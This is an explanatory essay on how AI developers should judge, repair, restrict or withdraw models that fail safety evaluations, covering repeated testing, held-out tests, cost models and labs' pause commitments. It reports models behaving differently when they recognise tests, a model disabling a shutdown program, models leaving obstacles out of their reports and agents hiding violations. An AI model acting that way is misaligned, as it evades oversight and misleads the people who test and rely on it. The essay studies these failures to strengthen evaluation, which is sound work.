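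Another check, which needs no such access, is to compare how the model does the same task in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference the evaluation differential, and prove that an average over both settings cannot reveal it, however many runs are included. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and passes because the limit is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points, the true rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the model should not have passed.

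A model's awareness that it is being tested usually casts doubt on passes, but it can affect failures too. A model may break a rule because it has concluded that nothing in the scenario is real. In Google DeepMind's experiment, in a third of the failed runs under the original instructions, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A developer might reasonably suspect that such a failure would not happen in real use, but under the FDA's rule the developer would have to show this, for example by making the scenario more realistic and finding that the failures stop.

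Some evaluations are inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator was right to decline. Developers should not treat an inconclusive test as a pass, because doing so favours models that are good at spotting tests.

### Tracing the fault

Once these checks have confirmed a failure, the developer needs to know where it arose, because that determines what a repair has to change and which other models may share the fault.

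The quickest step is to run the model with and without the surrounding software, such as the system prompt and filters. If the fault remains without that software, the developer can run the failed test on the saved checkpoints in order. A sudden rise in failures between two neighbouring checkpoints suggests that the training between them caused the fault. OpenAI, for example, suspected that users' thumbs-up ratings had made GPT-4o sycophantic. A developer can test such a suspicion by repeating the post-training without the suspected cause.

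If the fault is present from the earliest checkpoints, or if several models with the same base and different post-training all show it, the base model is the likelier source, but this is harder to establish. A base model has not yet learned to follow instructions, so the developer must give it some minimal post-training before most behavioural tests will work. Models with the same base also tend to share some post-training data, so a fault they have in common may not come from the base. An early checkpoint may also be too weak to find the shutdown program, in which case its failure to disable the program is not evidence that it lacks the tendency to do so.

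The FDA expects manufacturers to keep investigating even after rejecting a batch, because the same cause may have affected other batches, including some already on sale. The equivalent for an AI developer is testing the released models that share a base or a training method with the failed one. Cancelling a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not remove the need for these tests. Outsiders can do little of this testing because the checkpoints are on the developer's computers.

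### Why repeated attempts weaken a pass

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, which is more than the developer will accept, and the test requires 100 runs with no violations. The chance of passing is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13.3%. If the developer tests the model five times without changing it and accepts a single pass, the chance of failing every time is 0.867 to the power of 5, or about 49%. The model therefore has about a 51% chance of being accepted without any improvement.

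How reassuring a pass is also depends on how often safe models pass. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time, an unsafe one passes 13% of the time, and the model is equally likely to be either before the test. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes its only test is unsafe is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.95), or 12%. With five tries, a safe model is almost certain to pass at least once and an unsafe one has a 51% chance of doing so, so the chance that a model with at least one pass is unsafe rises to 0.51 / (0.51 + 1.00), or 34%.

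The 34% figure applies to someone who knows only that the model had five tries and passed at least one. Anyone who knows about a particular failure should be much more worried, because safe models rarely fail this test.

| What is known about the unchanged model | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 50% |
| It passed its only test | 12% |
| It had five tries and passed at least one | 34% |
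| It failed its only test | 95% |
| It failed once and then passed once | 71% |

A failure is weaker evidence that a model is unsafe if the test is noisier than this and safe models often fail it. If a safe model passed only 70% of the time, one failure followed by one pass would leave a 35% chance that the model is unsafe, instead of 71%. But before a developer uses noise to explain away a failure, it should measure that noise by running the test on models it already has good reason to trust.

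Drug regulators call repeating a test until it gives the desired answer "testing into compliance". Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) traces the lesson that this is improper to a 1993 court case, United States v. Barr Laboratories. The remedy for an unchanged model is to pool the results of all its tests. Five tests of 100 runs then count as one test of 500 runs, in which a model that misbehaves in 2% of runs would be expected to do so about ten times.

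### How many clean runs are enough

If a model completes 100 runs without a violation, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 3%, because a model that misbehaves in 3% of runs would still produce that result about 5% of the time. To put the rate below 1% with the same confidence, the developer needs 299 runs without a violation, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. If one violation occurs, the requirement rises to 473 runs.

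A longer test also makes a faulty model much less likely to pass through repeated attempts. The model with a 2% fault would pass a 299-run test about 0.2% of the time, and would pass at least once in five attempts only about 1% of the time. However, more safe models would fail. The safe model in the example, which passes 100 runs 95% of the time, would pass 299 only about 86% of the time. A developer can reduce these failures by planning a longer test that allows a few violations, provided it chooses the number allowed beforehand.

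These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Running one scenario 299 times shows very little about other scenarios, so the cases need to vary. A 1% limit may also be far too high, because an agent that handles a million tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day at that rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs, which is expensive when each run is a long task.

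Even a very long test covers only the situations its designers thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour, and the company then built new tests from those failures.

### Choosing the best of many variants

There is no public data on how often developers repeat a safety evaluation until a model passes. The best evidence of selective reporting comes from performance rankings, where the stakes are commercial. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private variants in the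 run-up to releasing Llama 4.

To see how much chance could affect the rankings, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the site under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places without improving its model. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, though this experiment does not depend on their being impartial.

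Developers test many checkpoints on the way to a release, so a model can pass a safety evaluation by chance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this criticism of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which described running the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model. If the company kept going until a snapshot passed, the released model might be a "lucky roll" that still had the other snapshots' faults.

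Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied that they had not worked this way. They said that their tests changed over time, that they had not trained hard against those tests, and that they stopped when they were reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. One of them added that testing many snapshots helps because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in at least one of them. This is a good argument, but only if the developer considers the earlier failures when judging the final snapshot. The same person acknowledged that Anthropic had not saved any evaluations for the end.

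### Training against the failed test

Developers usually train a model further before retesting it. If the training works, a later pass is evidence about the improved model. But if the developer trains on the failed test itself, or on very similar cases, the model can learn to behave well in those cases while keeping the fault everywhere else.

In the extreme case, an unsafe model learns the test so thoroughly that it always passes, while a safe model still passes at least 95% of the time. After a pass, someone who started from even odds would still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% or slightly more, so the pass is no evidence that the model is safe. Extra runs cannot help, because 299 clean runs on familiar cases show only that the model has learned those cases.

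Singh and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect, again for performance. They trained a model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited gains on other tasks.

Safety training may also teach a model to recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising that they were being tested. If so, the fault would be harder to find after the training than before it.

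Developers should still learn from failures, and a failed test is often the best guide to what needs repair. But once they have used a test to guide the repair, passing that same test can't prove that the repair worked.

### Held-out tests, full counts and outside retests

The main remedy is a held-out evaluation, a set of cases that nobody uses for training or for choosing between checkpoints. A separate team can write the cases and keep them from the people who train the model. The cases should differ from the failed test in setting and structure as well as wording. If a model disabled a shutdown program, for example, the held-out set might include other controls that get in the way of a task, such as spending limits or approval requirements.

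As nostalgebraist observes, a developer whose model fails a held-out test will presumably try to fix the problem, and the test then starts to guide training. The developer needs a new test set for the next attempt. New sets are expensive, especially for realistic tests of long tasks, so developers have good reason to run the final test rarely and only on a serious candidate.

Developers also need to count every attempt, including those on abandoned checkpoints and under alternative wordings, so that they can adjust the standard. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in 1% of runs. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5% across up to five independent attempts, a developer would need 457 clean runs in each attempt, compared with 299 for a single attempt. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company may test at once.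 Publishing the number of attempts would serve the same purpose for safety tests. Li and colleagues would add a measure of how easily the model recognises each test.

Outside retesting addresses a conflict of interest that counting tests cannot: the people who decide whether a failure was real usually want to release the model. An independent tester can hold the secret cases and run them once, but it needs enough access to do this properly. Fangcun had access only to the public service, so it could show that the wording changed DeepSeek's behaviour but could not look for the cause in the training. A developer can also undo the benefit by commissioning several outside tests and mentioning only the favourable one, so the count has to include every outside test.

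## Deciding between repair, restriction and discontinuation

A developer that has confirmed a failure and traced its cause can try to train the fault out, limit who may use the model and for what, or discontinue the model family. For most failures, repair is the right first step. Deciding when to stop repairing is harder, and developers have published very little that would answer that question.

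### What weighs in the decision

Severity is the first consideration because it determines how much risk of a false pass is tolerable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer can reasonably make several attempts to fix a chatbot that flatters users, but repeated attempts are too risky when one false pass could lead to harm on that scale.

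Withdrawing a model stops some harms but cannot undo others. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the earlier version, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or published weights. The decision to withhold or discontinue a model is fairly easy to reverse. A developer can release a withheld model later, and can revive a discontinued family if it has kept the weights. This favours holding a model back when the evidence is thin, and makes discontinuation less drastic than it sounds.

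A fault that returns after repair is evidence that the next repair will fail too, provided that the attempts differed from one another. Five small adjustments to the same training penalty are closer to one attempt than to five. A failed repair is stronger evidence if it targeted the traced cause of the fault. The developer should also count a fault that returns in another form, for example if an agent trained to stay within its permissions starts to hide its violations.

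When a fault reappears in the next generation, the developer needs to ask what the two models have in common. If they share a base model, that is a reason to abandon it. If their bases differ, the fault more likely comes from a method or data that the developer uses everywhere, and ending one model family would leave that source in place. The developer of GPT-6.2 Astra should ask this question, because the model tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so soon after GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honest reporting. Discontinuation is therefore the right remedy for a fairly narrow class of faults, those in a base model that later training cannot remove. The developer can fix a bad filter by replacing it, and a fault from post-training by going back to the base model and training again.

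Restriction works best against misuse, because the developer can confine a dangerous ability to users it has vetted. It does less about bad behaviour by the model itself, since an agent that exceeds its instructions will do so for a trustworthy customer too. In that case it is more useful to restrict the agent, for example by cutting off its internet access or having a person approve each consequential step. Either way, the developer should test the restricted product before relying on it.

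How much users lose when a model is withdrawn depends on their alternatives. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers missed an improvement but still had GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5's users lost a tool they were already using, and Mythos 5's partners lost one they used to defend against cyberattacks, so a withdrawal can itself reduce safety. These losses justify planning a withdrawal carefully, but they are a weak reason to keep a severely dangerous model in service when customers can move to the next best one.

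### When another repair is worth trying

A developer can make the decision explicit by comparing the likely gain from another repair with its cost. Take some invented figures. A successful repair is worth $400m and each attempt costs $60m. If the repair fails, the model still has a 0.13 chance of a false pass, as in the earlier 100-run example. A false pass causes $500m of harm. If p is the chance that the repair works, another attempt is worth, in millions of dollars:

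400p − 60 − (1 − p) × 0.13 × 500

The developer also has to estimate p. Someone who starts with no idea how hard the fault is to fix, and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, should put the next repair's chance of success at 1/(n + 2) after n failed repairs. Statisticians call this Laplace's rule of succession.

| Failed repairs so far | Chance the next one works | Expected gain | Cost of the attempt | Expected harm | Value of another attempt |
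|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $200m | $60m | $32.5m | +$107.5m |
| 1 | 1/3 | $133m | $60m | $43m | +$30m |
| 2 | 1/4 | $100m | $60m | $49m | −$9m |

The developer should therefore stop after the second failed repair. Another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 27%. The developer needs to consider only the next attempt, because each failure lowers the chance that later attempts will succeed.

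The calculation assumes that a repaired model always passes the test, that a model that fails causes no harm, and that the developer counts harm to other people as if it were its own loss. It also assigns no value to stopping, which assumes the staff and chips have no better use. Changing one figure at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change | When to stop |
|---|---|
| None | After the second failed repair |
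| Success is worth $300m | After the first |
| Success is worth $450m | After the third |
| Each attempt costs $50m | After the third |
| A false pass causes $50m of harm | After the fifth |
| A false pass causes $1bn of harm | After the first |
| A false pass causes $2.5bn of harm | Before any repair |
| The chance of a false pass is 0.2% | After the fifth |
| The chance of success starts at 1/4 and falls | Before any repair |
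| The chance of success stays at 40% | Never |

Modest errors in estimating revenue or cost change the answer by one attempt. The $300m row also applies to a developer that can already earn $100m from a safe, restricted version, because a full repair would then add only $300m. A developer with a good restricted version therefore has reason to give up on repair sooner.

The assumption about learning from failure matters far more. A developer that gives every new fix the same 40% chance of working, however many have failed, will never give up on repair. If the developer has traced the fault to the base model, it might reasonably give the first fix only a 25% chance, and at those odds it should not attempt repair. The developer should therefore locate the cause before spending money on repairs.

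A better test makes more repair attempts worthwhile. The 299-run test in the earlier example roughly achieves the 0.2% figure, ignoring its extra cost and the safe models it would reject. Training on the failed test has the opposite effect, because it pushes the chance of a false pass towards 100%. If that chance is above 56%, even the first repair isn't worth trying.

The harm figure is the hardest to defend. An average of $500m could mean a certain loss of that size or a 1 in 200 chance of a $100bn disaster. If the true chance of that disaster is 1 in 40, the average becomes $2.5bn and the developer should not attempt a repair for release. Nobody can measure such small chances well enough to tell 1 in 200 from 1 in 40. The $50m row could also describe a developer that causes an average of $500m in harm but expects to pay for only a tenth of it. That developer would attempt three repairs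 too many. The calculation is therefore most useful for faults with moderate, measurable costs. For catastrophic faults, it mainly shows how much the decision depends on the developer's guess about expected harm.

### What developers have promised

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Those conditions have since become looser in one important case, and they never included a rule for abandoning a model family.

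OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework sets no time limit on this halt.

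An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews those safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions or stronger measures. The listed options do not include discontinuing the model, and the group aims for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. The thresholds concern abilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and on staying within its task. Under the framework, such behaviour matters mainly as evidence about whether safeguards are sufficient.

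OpenAI had to apply the Critical clause in August 2026. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter isolation and monitoring, while many other workloads waited for the same controls. OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, so continuing some training did not clearly breach its promise to halt. But its response suggests that in practice a halt means stopping individual activities until each is secure enough to resume.

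The same announcement sets a deadline. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is useful because uncertainty leads to a pause. But it applies to a single training run or task, and OpenAI is not publicly known to have an equivalent for a model that keeps failing.

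OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes a safety review between research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards", a description that treats the failure as a delay. On 30 November it proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). These are all conditions for proceeding, so a developer could fail to meet them any number of times and still be free to try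 again.

Anthropic once had the clearest promise to stop. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

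Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, retains two narrower commitments to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

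Both promises apply only to models that Anthropic classes as "highly capable", meaning those that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost or that have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A less capable model could repeatedly fail an honesty test without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice to the company.

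Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that the old text stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause and did not make this depend on other companies. Both are right, since the promise was clear and Anthropic could withdraw it. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* concluded that voluntary commitments do not work and that governments need to set rules that companies cannot discard.

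Anthropic later said it would reassess its six-week training delay in January and extend it if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is very broad, and he gives no test for deciding whether it has been met.

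Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to committees. Its clause on dangerous abilities, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, provides for a response plan, reviewed and approved by corporate governance bodies, once a model reaches an alert threshold. The clause sets no number of failures and no deadline. Under Meta's more explicit Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not mitigate, and would not release one that posed a high risk.

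The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which these four companies and others signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, come closest to setting a condition for giving up. Each signatory promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise applies only to individual models, though, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic's statement that it cannot commit to industry-wide safety standards unilaterally is somewhat at odds with its having signed.

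| Promise | What triggers action | What allows work to resume | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Critical ability | A specified standard for safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, since August 2026 | A serious security alert; a safety review at each stage | Proof of a false alarm or a fix; a satisfactory review | 30 minutes to clear an alert |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A highly capable model, in two competitive situations | A strong safety case, matching rivals' protection, or loss of the lead | None |
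| Google DeepMind, clause on response plans | An alert threshold | Approval by governance bodies | None in the clause |
| Meta, 2025 | Critical risk | Sufficient mitigation | None |
| Seoul commitments | Risk above the company's threshold | Mitigation that brings it below | None for repairs |

None of these promises is known to set a number of failed repairs after which the developer must stop, or a condition for ending a model family.

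### How many chances a model should get

Some developers would object to a limit on repairs. After a failed test they know where to look, and post-training is much cheaper to redo than pre-training. If they abandon the model family, they have to start again with a new base model whose faults are unknown. A well-studied model with one known weakness may be safer than an unfamiliar one that has passed the same tests. This is a strong argument for the first repair and often for the second. It gets weaker with each failure, because the fixes based on the developer's understanding of the fault have not worked. It also depends on having a fresh test for each attempt.

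A preset limit on repair attempts helps because the developer chooses it before knowing which model will fail or how much money is at stake. This is true even if two isn't the right number. Outsiders can also check a count more easily than a judgment that the next repair looks promising. But a developer can manipulate the count by renaming a model, merging two attempts into one or making the test easier. Karnofsky reported a related problem with Anthropic's old policy. According to Transformer, he thought its commitments had created pressure to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments, for little safety benefit.

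That objection is serious, but it mostly applies to limits that force an outcome. A developer could make stopping the default after, say, two failed repairs, and require people outside the project to give written reasons for any further attempt. Failed repairs should be counted for each fault and base model, so that a new product name does not reset the count. The limit should be lower for severe faults. For a fault that could contribute to mass casualties, one failed repair is enough to justify stopping work towards release until the developer has a new explanation of the cause.

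Others would judge a model only by the risk it adds to what rivals already offer, since withholding it deprives its users without protecting anyone if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Fable 5 suspension. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's own wording is more restrictive. It may lower its requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release and judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a risk report if such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

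Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for abilities that are already widespread, but little sense for behaviour. An agent that deletes its user's files or hides its mistakes does new damage each time, even if a competitor's agent does the same. The comparison also depends on knowing how well rivals' safeguards work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information. A developer should therefore not use such a comparison to justify releasing a model that failed a behavioural test.

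A more radical criticism is that withholding a model from the public achieves little if the developer keeps using it. The public mostly gives a model ordinary tasks, but the company may let it write security software or help train its successor. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it expects the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI to arise first inside major AI companies. A model used there could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety.

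The criticism goes too far for dangerous abilities, because withholding a model keeps those abilities from millions of potential misusers and leaves mainly the risks of theft and misuse by insiders. The criticism is much more accurate for bad behaviour. Internal monitoring does help, and OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. But OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the use being monitored, so a developer may be tempted to cut it. When a model fails on honesty or on staying within its permissions, the decision to withhold it should also end its routine internal use with tools, except for isolated work to study or repair it.

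### Preparing for a withdrawal in advance

A developer may conclude that it should withdraw a model but find that it cannot do so without serious disruption. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) addresses this problem for models that turn out to be dangerous after release, adapting incident response from cybersecurity and other industries. The responses it describes range from blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model and disabling some functions to shutting the model down completely. The advice applies to models that people use through a service the developer controls, not to downloaded weights.

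"Deployment Corrections" divides the work of restricting or withdrawing a model into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Much of what makes a shutdown feasible is done during preparation. The developer needs a team responsible for the plan, agreed grounds for acting and a person with the authority to act, and it should rehearse the plan. Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off for everyone because it lacked an intermediate option, a way to block only the users whom the government's order covered.

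A fallback model makes a withdrawal much less disruptive. The developer keeps an earlier model running, with enough spare computing capacity to take over, and checks in advance that customers' software works with it. The developer also has to run the failed evaluation on the fallback, which may have the same fault. For some customers, such as a hospital that has built a model into its daily work, a sudden change of model could be dangerous. The developer should know who these customers are and agree with them beforehand how they would switch or manage without the model for a time.

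Notice to customers has to begin with the contract. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers agree with their downstream users that these corrections are permitted, so that customers know from the start that their access may change or end at short notice. For a dangerous model, the contract should allow the developer to suspend access immediately, and require it to explain why promptly, name a fallback and provide a way to report any critical service that has stopped working. Cloud companies that resell the model need the same terms, or they may keep offering it after the developer has stopped.

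## How sunk costs and careers keep failing models alive

Even a developer with a stopping rule and a rehearsed withdrawal plan may use neither, because the people who must decide have often worked on the model for a long time and tied their reputations to it. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. It is the same whether a project continues or ends, so it should not affect that decision. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing project, especially one that the decision-maker chose. Both could lead a developer to keep trying to repair a model that it should withdraw.

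### Experiments on failing investments

Research on escalation of commitment began with Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). In the experiment, 240 business students played an executive dividing a company's research money. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10m, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20m between the two. Students gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves. An executive who approved training a base model that later fails its tests is in much the same position.

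Later studies have only partly confirmed this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found that responsibility made no detectable difference. People put more money into the line that was doing better. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice in writing. They considered it irrelevant to the hypothesis, but having to defend a choice may make people more committed to it, and executives regularly have to defend their budgets.

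FORRT's catalogue of replications lists that failure and one mixed result in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *Escalation bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek) found little sign of escalation in marketing decisions across seven comparisons. Personal responsibility probably matters in some conditions, but nobody has established exactly which.

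The evidence that past spending matters, regardless of who chose it, is somewhat stronger. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The $10m project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and far more economical plane. Other students considered the same project before any money had been spent on it, and two other groups judged a company described in the third person.

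| Version of the story | Would spend the money |
|---|---|
| You run the company; $1m would finish the project | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You run the company; $1m would start it | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You run the company; $10m would start it | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company; $1m would finish the project | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company; $1m would start it | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The difference between the two groups may not be due only to sunk costs, because the students were offered different deals. Those who finished the project would get a $10m plane for another $1m, whereas those who started one would pay the full price of whatever they got. Finishing is therefore the better bargain even for someone who does not care about waste, although an outclassed plane may not be worth $1m either. Arkes and Blumer accept that their more complicated stories leave room for other explanations.

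Their simpler tests avoid this problem. In one scenario, people had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another, both nonrefundable and on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more, yet 33 of 61 chose the expensive one. In another test, a theatre sold season tickets at full price or at one of two randomly assigned discounts. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 in the discount groups. Each group had only 17 to 19 people, and the difference disappeared in the second half of the season. If the effect of sunk costs also fades over time in companies, pausing before deciding on another repair might help.

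The most important finding for repair decisions is that people who had already spent money on the plane were more optimistic about it. When Arkes and Blumer asked them to estimate its chance of financial success, their average answer was 41%, compared with 34% among people who had not spent money. A gap of seven percentage points would be enough to change the decision in the earlier worked example. After two failed repairs, the chance of success was 25%, just below break-even. A team that put it at 32% would expect to gain about $24m, so it could apply the formula correctly and still make the wrong decision.

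Teaching people about sunk costs doesn't seem to help. When Arkes and Blumer repeated the ski question, about a third of economics students who had covered the concept that term chose the $100 trip, as did about a third of psychology students who had never taken economics.

All this evidence comes from individuals, mostly students, making small or imaginary decisions. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios but did the reverse in a behavioural task. The size of the effect in a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is therefore unknown.

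### Why drug companies struggle to end projects

Drug development is the closest industrial parallel, because projects are long and expensive and most of them fail. In the short commentary *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) argue that companies should end weak projects earlier, and that the main obstacles are more behavioural, cultural and organisational than technical. They base this on experience of the industry, not on measurement.

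Dennis Lendrem gives an example in The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*. In 1990 he attended a meeting about whether to apply to begin human trials of a drug with unpromising data. The argument for applying immediately was that another toxicity study would cause delay and "might even yield further negative data". The company also had an annual quota of applications to meet. An AI team with a launch date has the same reason to avoid another evaluation.

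Under quotas of this kind, moving a project forward helps a person's career, whatever the project's merits. Peck and colleagues suggest rewarding good decisions instead of good outcomes, and dropping progress targets or tying them to quality. They also suggest that companies calculate opportunity costs, meaning what the same people and money could achieve elsewhere, and let staff find out how their early decisions turned out. In an AI company, a team that quickly establishes that a model cannot be repaired would then do as well at its next pay review as a team that launches one. The review should also credit the team for the chips it frees for other work.

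Working faster can make the problem worse. Lendrem says that drug companies halved the development time of successful drugs by 2010, largely by doing tasks in parallel. But most drugs fail, so the companies also spent more on each failure before they stopped it. Similarly, AI developers who prepare a launch while safety tests are still running have more to write off if the model fails.

In *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2020), McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues call the reluctance to end failing projects "progression bias" and argue that it is likely to be stronger in start-ups with only one or a few drugs. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with one main model line would find it harder to withdraw a failing model than a developer with several.

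A good objection to ending projects early is that promising and hopeless ones often look alike. *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, a Chinese commentary reposted by ipsvirus (2015), raises this objection alongside the plan from Peck and colleagues. Statins did not work in their first animal model, the antidepressant Prozac failed its first mid-stage trial, and the first proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid) to reach human trials was too toxic. The commentary argues that strict early stopping would have prevented many of history's most successful drugs.

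The first two examples are persuasive, but they concern drugs that seemed not to work. The third concerns safety and supports a narrower kind of stopping, since a company can abandon a toxic compound and still pursue the same idea with another. An AI developer can likewise abandon a base model and still build the product it wanted. However, according to the commentary, drug companies end about 90% of projects before human trials and 90% of the rest later, so their staff are used to it. Ending a flagship AI model is much rarer and more conspicuous, and probably harder on the careers of those who built it.

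### When past spending is a reason to continue

Some economists think it is often sensible to consider sunk costs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that past spending can be a rational factor in decisions because it carries information, it affects reputation, and money and time are limited.

Information is the most important of these for a failing model. Someone with eleven keys, one of which must fit, should become more hopeful after each key fails. A developer is in this position if it has a complete list of possible causes and each failed repair rules one out. If the list is incomplete, each failure is a sign that the real cause is not on it, and the chance of success falls, as the earlier calculation assumed. The developer should say which situation it thinks it is in before starting the next repair.

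If a company drops products quickly, customers may also hesitate to build on its next one. A developer that has used up its computing budget may be unable to train a new base model for months. These are real drawbacks of withdrawing a model, but they lie in the future, so a developer can estimate them without considering how much it has already spent.

The same is true of the value of reusing a base model in other products. Suppose a model cost $500m to train, a replacement would cost $300m, and $60m of further work has a 40% chance of making the old model usable. Trying to fix the old model first has an expected cost of 60 + 0.6 × 300, or $240m, which is $60m less than replacing it immediately. If the chance is only 15%, the expected cost rises to $315m and the developer should replace the model. The break-even chance is 20%. The $500m already spent does not affect the result. The example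 leaves out delay and the harm from a false pass, which would both raise the break-even point if they are greater for the old model.

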